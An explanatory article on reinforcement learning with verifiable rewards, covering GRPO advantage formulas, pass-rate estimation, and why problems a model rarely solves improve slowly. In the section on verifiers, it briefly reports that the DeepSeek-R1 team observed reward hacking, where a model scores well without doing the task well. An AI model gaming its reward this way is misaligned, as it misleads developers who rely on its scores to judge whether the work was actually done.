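# Why reinforcement learning stalls on problems a language model almost never solves

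## Training language models on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Because the model is shown no solutions and learns only from its own attempts, its progress depends heavily on how often those attempts succeed. A growing body of research studies problems that the model almost never solves.

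Developers apply RLVR after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token over a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate good responses to a smaller set of prompts. Good demonstrations are expensive to collect (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and a model trained on a fixed set of them does not adapt to new criteria without retraining. In both stages, developers supply the text that the model should learn to produce. In RLVR, they supply only a problem and a way to check the answer, so the model has to generate the solution itself.

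GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual algorithm for RLVR, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned model still supplied the scores. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave RLVR its name later that year. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then described R1-Zero, a model whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calls the method "the standard recipe" for post-training on reasoning tasks.

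The starting model is the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning because its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model tried. More commonly, developers fine-tune the model first and finish with RLVR, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

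### One training step

The training program draws a problem from the training set and has the model write G complete attempts at it. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the G rollouts form a group. The model samples each token at random according to its probabilities, so the rollouts differ, sometimes from the first line. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives eight as a common group size. Training for DeepSeek-R1 used 16.

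Next comes the verifier, a program that gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the DeepSeek-R1 team had the model put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, they ran the model's code against a fixed suite of test cases. (They also gave an equally weighted reward for keeping to the required layout, which has nothing to do with getting the answer right.)

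Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly used a learned reward. People compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a second model to predict their preferences. The DeepSeek-R1 team avoided this for reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. A program that checks answers takes very little compute and returns the same score every time, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it is hard to game as long as passing the check means doing the task. But the method works only where such a check exists, which mostly rules out open-ended helpfulness. The main results therefore come from mathematics and code, and almost entirely from models with at least 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*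 (2026).

GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. For rollout i with reward r_i,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than the model usually does on that problem. GRPO estimates the model's usual performance with the group mean. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, gets its estimate from a second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation by doing without that network.

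Last, the algorithm changes the model's parameters. Leaving refinements aside, rollout i contributes a change proportional to

A_i × the average, over the rollout's tokens, of ∇ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the token, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that increases log π fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, making the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative advantage does the opposite. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training discourages a correct line of algebra in a failed solution as much as the mistake that followed it. Murphy calls this way of estimating values "statistically quite inefficient".

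The refinements mostly keep the model from changing too much at once. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 team generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 32 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The model is updated after each batch, so by the last one it differs slightly from the model that generated the rollouts. GRPO therefore clips the update, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past a set ratio in the intended direction. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out this penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reasoning that it protects against a learned reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, and that a rule-based verifier does not have this weakness.

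### Two groups of eight

If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive advantages total +3.46 and the six negative ones total −3.46, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero.

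Liu and colleagues proposed a variant without the division, A_i = r_i − group mean, which they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The same group then yields +0.75 and −0.25. Their objection to dividing was that the standard deviation is small when nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, so that the division gives such problems extra weight in the update. The effect is easy to compute. With c correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(c(G − c))/G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. It follows that a correct rollout has a GRPO advantage of √((G − c)/c) and a wrong one −√(c/(G − c)). For groups of eight:

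| Correct rollouts | GRPO: each correct | GRPO: each wrong | No division: each correct | No division: each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean of 0. GRPO's formula would then divide zero by zero, but in practice the denominator includes a small constant, as in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), so every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't change the model, however much compute the eight attempts used. The advantages are also zero when all eight succeed. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model therefore learns only from groups with at least one correct and one wrong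 rollout, and how often such groups occur depends on how often the model solves the problem.

### Sparse reward and exploration

Reinforcement learning is much older than its use on language models, and an established term for this kind of difficulty is sparse reward. In Murphy's definition, a task has sparse reward when the reward is zero for almost all situations and actions, so the learner gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches the goal. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a program that starts out playing random chess moves against a grandmaster-level opponent, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program loses every game and scores −1 each time, so all moves look equally bad.

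The reward in RLVR is also sparse within each rollout, because a solution may run to thousands of tokens and the only reward comes after the last one.

Exploration means trying actions whose value the learner doesn't yet know instead of ones it already knows are good. Many reinforcement learning systems explore deliberately, for example by taking a random action some fixed fraction of the time. In the plain form of RLVR, a language model explores only through the randomness of its sampling. Developers can adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature. At low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and as the temperature rises it picks less likely tokens more often.

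### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that a single rollout on it is correct. It belongs to a problem and a model together, and it changes as the model trains. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

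*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example programming problems on which the model Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, eight attempts give a 77% chance of solving the problem with pass rate 0.17, while a hundred attempts give only about a 39% chance of solving the one at 0.005. Over all 164 problems in the paper's test set, HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

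A model with a high pass@100 can still give a user the wrong answer, because someone has to find a correct sample among the hundred. Chen and colleagues measured this gap on a further fine-tuned version of Codex. At least one of 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was correct on only 44.5%. Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct answer in k attempts, and researchers dispute what comparing it before and after training shows.

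The true pass rate is unknown, so experimenters estimate it from n rollouts of which c are correct. Simply putting c/n in place of p in the formula gives an answer that is too low on average when k is greater than 1. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upward, so an underestimate of p raises the computed chance of failure by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead:

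pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all selections of k rollouts that contain only failures.

If a model solves a problem once in 256 rollouts, a random selection of 64 of them includes the success with probability 64/256, so the pass@64 estimate is 25%. The cruder method gives 22%. Both estimates depend on a single successful rollout. If the true pass rate is exactly 1 in 256, a fresh batch of 256 rollouts will contain no successes about 37% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero.

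Low pass rates can also be misleading because a verifier that checks only final answers passes lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues sorted the roughly 7,400 problems of a widely used mathematics training set by the form of their answers and found that 56% had answers from a small, bounded set. For almost a quarter of the problems, the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, which a blind guess gets right 4.8% of the time. A pass rate of a few percent on such a problem may come entirely from guessing.

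### Training problems and held-out tests

A claim that RLVR has improved a model can refer to the problems it trained on or to held-out problems. A higher pass rate on a training problem shows that the updates had an effect, but not that the model learned something it can use on other problems, since it may have trained on the same problem many times.

Keeping a test separate from the training data takes some effort because pretraining covers so much of the internet. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing programming exercises. Lambert and colleagues removed training data that overlapped with their tests. They also set aside other tests and did not look at those scores while developing the model, so that they could later check how much their design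 choices had overfit to the tests they did look at.

A model's results on training problems and held-out problems can diverge within a single run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. The run went through the training problems about 13 times, with eight rollouts per problem. Mean reward on held-out problems rose sharply, to a best value of 0.581 at step 430, though it stayed below the training reward on average. Later in the run, the model kept improving on its training problems while its held-out results fell behind.

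## Which problems improve and which do not

The average score can rise a lot during a training run while the pass rates on many problems barely change. To see where the improvement comes from, researchers group problems by their pass rate before training and track each group separately. Pass rates usually rise most on problems the model already solves some of the time, and they rise little on problems it almost never solves.

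### Sorting problems by starting pass rate

*DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai et al., 2025) describes this pattern in competitive programming. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it with standard RLVR on the 175 problems of LiveCodeBench V6, a programming benchmark, and grouped the problems by the accuracy of the first eight rollouts on each. The middle groups improved fastest. Problems with high initial accuracy improved modestly, as expected with little left to gain, and those with low initial accuracy stagnated. Smaller runs, on four problems and on one, also included problems that barely improved. Zhu and colleagues conclude that standard training struggles with difficult cases and may create a "capability ceiling".

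In the paper's comparison of training strategies, however, plain training on all 175 problems reduced the model's overall success rate per attempt on them from 54.9% to 52.2%. The stagnation may therefore be partly due to the training recipe as well as the low pass rates.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, measured the effect much more finely. They used MATH, a collection of competition mathematics with 7,500 training questions, together with a 500-question test set, and two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each question they drew 256 answers from the model before training and 256 after it. They sorted the questions into bins by the number of correct answers before training, then compared the average pass rate in each bin before and after. For the 1.5B model, they give these gains on the training questions:

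| Correct answers out of 256 before training | Pass rate this corresponds to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown, but low | 0.5 |
| 1–4 | 0.4–1.6% | 0.6 |
| 17–64 | 6.6–25% | 24.7 |
| 65–128 | 25–50% | 36.6 |

Training raised average accuracy on these questions from 64.0% to 80.9%. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts barely changed, from 97.2% before training to 97.1% after.

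An average can hide questions that moved in opposite directions, so Kim and colleagues also made a transition matrix, a grid with a row for each bin before training and a column for each bin after it. Each cell counts the questions that went from one bin to the other. On the test set, 78 questions started in the bin for 65–128 correct answers. Of these, 65 moved up a bin, 12 stayed and one fell. Only 18 questions started in the bin for 1–4 correct answers. Of these, 11 (61.1%) stayed, three (16.7%) dropped to zero and four rose.

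The 1.5B comparison has two weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used a trained model that Liu and colleagues had released with their work on Dr. GRPO. It was trained only on levels 3 to 5 of MATH's five difficulty levels, so some of the "training questions" in the table were not used to train it. Kim and colleagues also prompted it with a different template from the one they used for the starting model, and small models can be sensitive to such differences. Neither problem affects the 3B model, which they trained on all 7,500 questions and prompted the same way before and after. It showed the same pattern with a smaller overall gain, from 59.3% to 67.9%. However, they took that model from step 150 of a short run, so the comparison does not show what longer training would have done.

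### A video model, and the value of hard training problems

A similar contrast appears outside language models. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution, which a program checked against the puzzle's rules. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, success on mazes rose steadily from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle where coloured paths must join pairs of endpoints without crossing, success began at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%, a difference of one puzzle in a test set of 1,000.

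FlowFree differs from a maze in more than its success rate, so the comparison can't prove that rare success caused the stall. The model reached 7.9% when the reward also gave credit for partly correct solutions, so it was able to learn the task. How its few successes were distributed is less clear. If it had solved every puzzle 2.4% of the time, about a third of the 16-rollout groups would have contained a success. More plausibly, it solved a few easy puzzles fairly often and never solved most of the others.

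*DRIVE* and Kim and colleagues' paper track progress on the problems themselves, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines which training problems make a model better at other problems. It classifies a training problem as easy if all eight rollouts from the starting model are correct, hard if none are, and medium otherwise. Training on medium problems produced the largest gains on mathematics benchmarks for both the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Easy problems gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. In one comparison across five benchmarks, a model trained only on hard problems averaged 30.9%, against 36.7% for a model trained on the full set.

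The same paper describes a more extreme test in which each run trained on a single problem, with ten problems chosen from each difficulty class. Runs on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved the model's test accuracy. Runs on hard problems varied widely, with some raising accuracy and others lowering it. None of the trained models solved any of the hard test questions, whichever class their training problem came from.

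### Measuring a pass rate near zero

All of these results depend on estimates of small probabilities, and a problem with no observed successes may still have a pass rate above zero. If the pass rate is p, the chance of 256 failures in a row is (1 − p)^256, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 1.2%. Kim and colleagues therefore say only that, with 95% confidence, a question in their lowest bin has a pass rate below 1.2%. With eight rollouts, that limit is 31%. A problem that the model solves one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so a group of "hard" problems chosen this way can contain many that are only moderately hard.

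Chance could also explain the three test questions that dropped to zero. As calculated earlier, a question with a pass rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of no success in a fresh batch of 256. That chance falls to about 13%, 5% and 2% for pass rates of 2, 3 and 4 in 256. If the 18 questions in that row were spread evenly over these four rates and training had no effect on them, two or three would drop to zero by luck on average. Three did, so they are poor evidence that training made hard questions worse.

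At least two questions also moved the other way, from no correct answers to at least one. The 1.5B model had no correct answer on 14 of the 500 test questions before training and on 15 afterwards, a net increase of only one, even though at least three questions had dropped to zero. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise describes problems entering and leaving the set that a model can solve in 256 attempts.

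Sorting problems by a small number of rollouts also causes regression to the mean. Some problems land in the lowest group because the model was unlucky on them, and a second sample will tend to show a higher pass rate even if the model has not changed. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MagicBeanStalk*. They took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight attempts, and gave the model eight more attempts before training it further. It solved 9.5% of the problems at least once. After training on new problems derived from the hard ones, it solved 25.0%, but more than a third of those successes would have appeared without the training.

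Regression to the mean can't explain the flat line in *DRIVE*, because it should push the lowest groups up. It is more of a problem for studies that claim a model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. To account for it, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, takes the trained model's score on problems the starting model failed in all eight attempts and subtracts the starting model's score on problems the trained model failed in all eight attempts, so that lucky successes in the two scores tend to cancel.

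Length limits also make some problems look harder than they are. If the model reaches its token limit before giving an answer, the verifier marks the rollout wrong, however good the reasoning was. On one set of mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of problems it failed on all eight attempts fell from 33.1% to 10.6% without further training.

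When answers have a token limit, a model can raise its score by learning to finish sooner, which affects comparisons before and after training. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they had started from, all of which write out long reasoning before answering. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher within 4,000 tokens, they averaged 68% and their starting models averaged 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on those problems. Under the 4,000-token limit, many of them would have looked like problems the starting models couldn't solve.

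Sometimes a model fails a problem because the answer key is wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives the example of a man who takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7.00 each, so he spends $41 a day and $574 in total. The problem is to find the total, but the key lists 41, so the verifier marked the model's answer of 574 wrong. A better model would keep failing this problem, and training that raised the pass rate would teach the model a mistake.

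These errors matter a lot for claims about which problems improve, but they may matter less for training itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two similar rules for removing problems by difficulty. The rules produced very different lists of "hard" problems, and one removed about 5.0% of the usable training signal while the other removed 27.6%. Yet over five runs each, the resulting models differed by less than one point in held-out accuracy. The experiment was too small to show that the rules were equivalent.

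### Few points, a small multiple, or no gain

Saying that hard problems don't improve can mean that their pass rates rise by only a few percentage points, rise by a smaller factor than those of other problems, or don't rise at all. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

There is good evidence that hard problems usually gain fewer points, but this is partly arithmetic. A problem whose pass rate rises from 0.5% to 3% has improved sixfold but gained only 2.5 points, so on a chart of average gains it looks almost stationary next to one that went from 40% to 70%. Another sixfold increase would take the first problem to 18%, where many groups of eight attempts contain a success. A problem that gains few points may therefore still be on its way to being solved.

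By a rough estimate from Kim and colleagues' results, rarely solved questions also improve less in proportion to their starting pass rates, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in percentage points. If each bin starts at its middle pass rate, the 0.6-point gain in the 1–4 bin multiplies a rate of about 1% by about 1.6. In the 17–64 bin, the 24.7-point gain raises the rate from about 16% to 41%, a factor of 2.6. In the 65–128 bin, the rate roughly doubles, from about 38% to 74%. The estimate is sensitive to where questions fall within the lowest bin. If most of them had only one success, their pass rates would have grown by a factor closer to 2.5, and the lag would nearly disappear.

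The claim that hard problems don't improve at all has the weakest support. The best evidence for it is FlowFree, where success rates stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout training. But with 1,000 test puzzles, the margin of error at 2.4% is about one percentage point, so a rise of about a quarter, to roughly 3%, could have gone undetected. In Kim and colleagues' lowest bin, success rates rose by an average of 0.5 points across about 210 training questions. A small increase on nearly all of them would produce that average, but so would two questions rising to 50% while the rest stayed at zero.

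Other experiments found substantial gains. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the starting model failed all 32 attempts on 82 of 512 held-out problems. After 20 steps of training that rewarded correct answers, the average pass rate on those 82 had risen by 9.8 points, and after 60 steps by 15.3 points. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of this. Lu and colleagues resampled their untrained model on problems it had failed eight times, a less strict test than 32 failures, and only 1.7% of the new attempts were correct. Some of the improvement may have come from more attempts finishing within the 4,096-token limit. The 82 hard problems still gained less than the others that had room to improve. The pass rate rose by 45.3 points on the 121 problems that the starting model had sometimes solved but for which its most frequent answer was wrong.

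Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined a much larger set of 18 training runs from two starting models. Duan studied held-out problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts, a pass rate below 10%. Ten of the runs began from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, including the trained 1.5B model that Kim and colleagues used. On 249 rarely solved problems, the average gain in these ten runs ranged from 1.47 to 7.57 points. Duan had set aside another 146 problems because the starting model often failed to give a final answer on them, and training corrects that failure, which inflates the apparent gain.

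Within this range, the starting pass rate was a poor guide to which problems would improve. Its correlation with the average gain, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, was 0.19 for one starting model and 0.29 for the other. Yet largely the same problems improved across independent runs from the same starting model, even when different groups used different algorithms. Duan estimates from this overlap that an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9. Between the two starting models, the gains had a correlation of only 0.25 on problems that both could solve up to half the time. Whether a rarely solved problem improves therefore depends on something about how a particular model handles it, and the pass rate captures only a small part of that.

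## Why a rarely solved problem produces almost no learning

All the problems in Duan's comparison started with pass rates below 10%, and within that range the pass rate was a poor guide to which would improve. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the pass rate matters a great deal for two reasons. First, most groups of rollouts drawn for a hard problem contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Second, the gradient is flat, so the average update for a hard problem is small and barely changes its pass rate. Drawing more rollouts makes all-wrong groups less common, but even an unlimited number would leave the average update almost unchanged.

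### How often a group is mixed

A group of G rollouts is all right with probability p^G and, as in the pass@k formula, all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. As Xia and colleagues set out, the chance of a mixed group is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

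When p is far below 1/G, the formula is close to Gp, so halving the pass rate halves the number of mixed groups. With eight rollouts per visit, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% produces a mixed group about once in 125 visits. Groups of 64 produce one about every 16 visits, but each visit uses eight times as many rollouts. Either way, it takes roughly 1,000 rollouts to get one mixed group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 rollouts per problem. With eight rollouts per group, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong, falling to 17% with 64 per group. Easy problems account for much of this, since the model solved 7.2% of the problems in every rollout and 4.0% in none.

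### The average update

It is tempting to conclude that all-wrong groups are the whole reason for slow learning. But suppose we average the update over every group, counting the ones that teach nothing as zeros. Without division by the standard deviation, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average is

(G − 1)/G × ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient of the pass rate, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. For groups of eight, the average is 7/8 of the true gradient at every pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contribute nothing, and the other 8% contribute enough to make up the same 7/8. Raising G to a million would make nearly every group mixed, yet it would increase the average update by only a seventh.

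Small groups make learning on hard problems erratic because the updates arrive in rare bursts, and training runs are short enough for this to matter. If a run visits a problem 13 times with eight rollouts per visit, and the pass rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of getting even one group with both successes and failures is about 10%. Between successes, updates from other problems keep changing the model and may lower the pass rate further, an effect called interference.

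All-wrong groups explain why a particular run may learn nothing from a hard problem. But learning would be slow even with unlimited rollouts, because of ∇p itself.

### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a single number θ determines the pass rate on one problem:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the pass rate is 50%, and at θ = −4.6 it is 1%. The slope of this curve is dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Gradient ascent changes θ in proportion to the slope, so with a learning rate of 1 and unlimited rollouts,

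dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

The pass rate changes at the speed of θ multiplied by the slope again:

dp/dt = (dp/dθ) × (dθ/dt) = p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) therefore appears twice in the growth rate of p. When the pass rate is low, θ moves slowly because few rollouts succeed, and a given movement in θ adds little to p because the sigmoid is flat at its lower end. The pass rate grows about 640 times faster at 50% than at 1%.

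Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from a starting pass rate p₀ up to 0.5 gives the time needed to reach 50%:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

This comes to about 108 units of time starting from a success rate of 1% and 3.6 starting from 30%. The units depend on the learning rate, so only the ratio is meaningful, and the 1% problem takes 30 times as long. When p₀ is small, the term 1/p₀ dominates, so a problem the model solves a tenth as often takes about ten times as long.

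Most of the wait comes at the beginning. On the way from 1% to 50%, the pass rate needs nearly half the total time just to reach 2%. A researcher who stopped the run at that point would see a problem that had hardly moved, although nothing was preventing it from being learned. (Plateaus followed by sudden jumps are common in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards.)

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

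The original GRPO formula gives hard problems extra weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the division does in the limit of large groups. GRPO then increases the arcsine of √p instead of p itself. In the one-parameter model, θ now moves at speed √(p(1 − p)), and the time to reach 50% becomes

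T = 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))

That is about 19.7 units from 1% and 1.7 from 30%, so the rarer problem takes 11 times as long instead of 30.

Real groups are not large, though. When p is far below 1/G, a mixed group almost always contains exactly one success, and its standard deviation is then always the same. Dividing by it multiplies every update by one constant, roughly √(G − 1). The constant is about 3 for groups of eight, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calculates, and about 8 for groups of 64. The learning time again grows in proportion to 1/p₀. Integrating the average update numerically for groups of eight gives the last column of this table:

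| Starting pass rate | Unlimited rollouts, no division | Unlimited rollouts, division | Groups of eight, division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 108 | 19.7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 387 |

With groups of eight, a problem the model initially solves 1% of the time takes about 23 times as long to learn as one it initially solves 30% of the time. Division should help the model learn from rare successes, but most of that benefit requires much larger groups.

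A simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows the effect over a whole training set. It trained 6,000 independent one-parameter problems for 150 steps in groups of eight, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Some of that gap may come from larger steps on all problems, since the standard deviation is never more than 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

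Division can also let one lucky success change the model a lot, because the advantage of a rare correct rollout grows like √((1 − p)/p), without limit as p approaches zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) leaves division out for this reason.

How much weaker the learning signal is at a 1% pass rate than at 50% depends on the measure. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists several measures, all largest at 50%. With groups of eight, a mixed group is about 13 times less likely at 1% than at 50%, and the expected number of pairs of one right and one wrong rollout is 25 times smaller. In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) derive the average absolute size of the advantage, 2√(p(1 − p)), which is only five times smaller at 1%. These figures describe how strongly a problem pushes the parameters. The factor of 640 is much larger because it also includes how little the pass rate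 changes in response.

### Other update rules

Theorists have also found slow escapes from low success rates in settings richer than the one-parameter model. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses among several options, each with its own parameter. Under exact gradients, an option's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the parameter of a good option that the policy almost never picks grows very slowly.

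A second-best option can slow learning further. In one of their examples, three options pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts out choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The 0.9 option pays far more than the average and is chosen more often than the best one, so its probability rises first and it becomes the dominant choice. Ordinary gradient ascent needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. This can't happen on a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, because every wrong answer scores 0 and so can't beat the average. It can happen across problems, when a habit that works on most of them fails on the hard ones.

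Mei and Osband also prove that an update can escape much faster if it ignores every action that scores below average. For a range of starting points, the time to escape then grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the best action was at the start. But their proof requires separate parameters for each situation, and they construct a counterexample with shared parameters in which the method settles on a worse policy.

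*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyzes a model in which the flat gradient largely disappears. Each step finds the best new distribution over responses, subject to a penalty for moving away from the previous one. Without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, every step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, however low they are. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes only about 5.4 times as long as raising it from 30% to 50%, or about 3.3 times as long with division. Limiting how far probabilities can move causes much milder delays than limiting how far parameters can move.

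But this result assumes unlimited rollouts. Heckel and colleagues then account for the rollouts needed to find successes by weighting each unit of training time by 1/p. On that measure, the problem at 1% takes 47 times as long as the one at 30% without division, and 17 times as long with it. A better update rule can offset much of the effect of the flat gradient, but training still depends on finding correct rollouts to learn from.

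The length of a solution may matter less than one would expect. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model of an agent that has to finish its movement close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target, but did not grow with the number of moves before the reward. The chance p of hitting the target also falls exponentially with distance, and learning time is again roughly proportional to 1/p. The model gives each move its own parameters, so it may understate how hard it is to assign credit among the thousands of tokens in a solution.

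In the same model, learning was much faster when the target varied widely between episodes and one set of weights had to handle every target. The delay grew polynomially instead of exponentially. The weights grew temporarily, which made the agent's movements more varied and helped it find the target. Vastola and Rajan call this an implicit curriculum.

### Counting successful groups

The one-parameter model treats every problem as if it had its own parameters. In a language model, problems share parameters, so success on one can raise the pass rate on others that need the same skill. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how often a shared skill has to succeed before a model learns it.

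Researchers built a puzzle world in which obstacles block the exit of a room. Each obstacle has a tool that usually works. A key, for example, opens a locked chest 80% of the time. For about one obstacle in 20, the rule has changed, so the usual tool never works but another tool in the room does, such as a hammer for the chest. All failures look the same, so the player can't distinguish bad luck from a changed rule. After two failures with the key, the probability that the rule has changed has risen from 5% to 57%, and switching to the hammer is the better choice.

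The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million of these games, which let them control how often the models saw a player switch in time. Depending on the set of games, the switch appeared in anywhere from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 decisions after two failures. The researchers then applied GRPO without division, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. A standard run used 102,400 attempts.

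The model usually learned the skill completely or not at all. In 138 of 210 runs, it didn't learn to switch on any of the nine test rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and only some of them in the other 19. In one successful run, the model never tried switching on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even reduced the small probability the models started with by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards in ordinary games.

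The best predictor of whether a run would learn the skill was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the model before reinforcement learning began. Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of learning the skill. With 10, about one run in ten learned it, and with 80, about nine in ten did.

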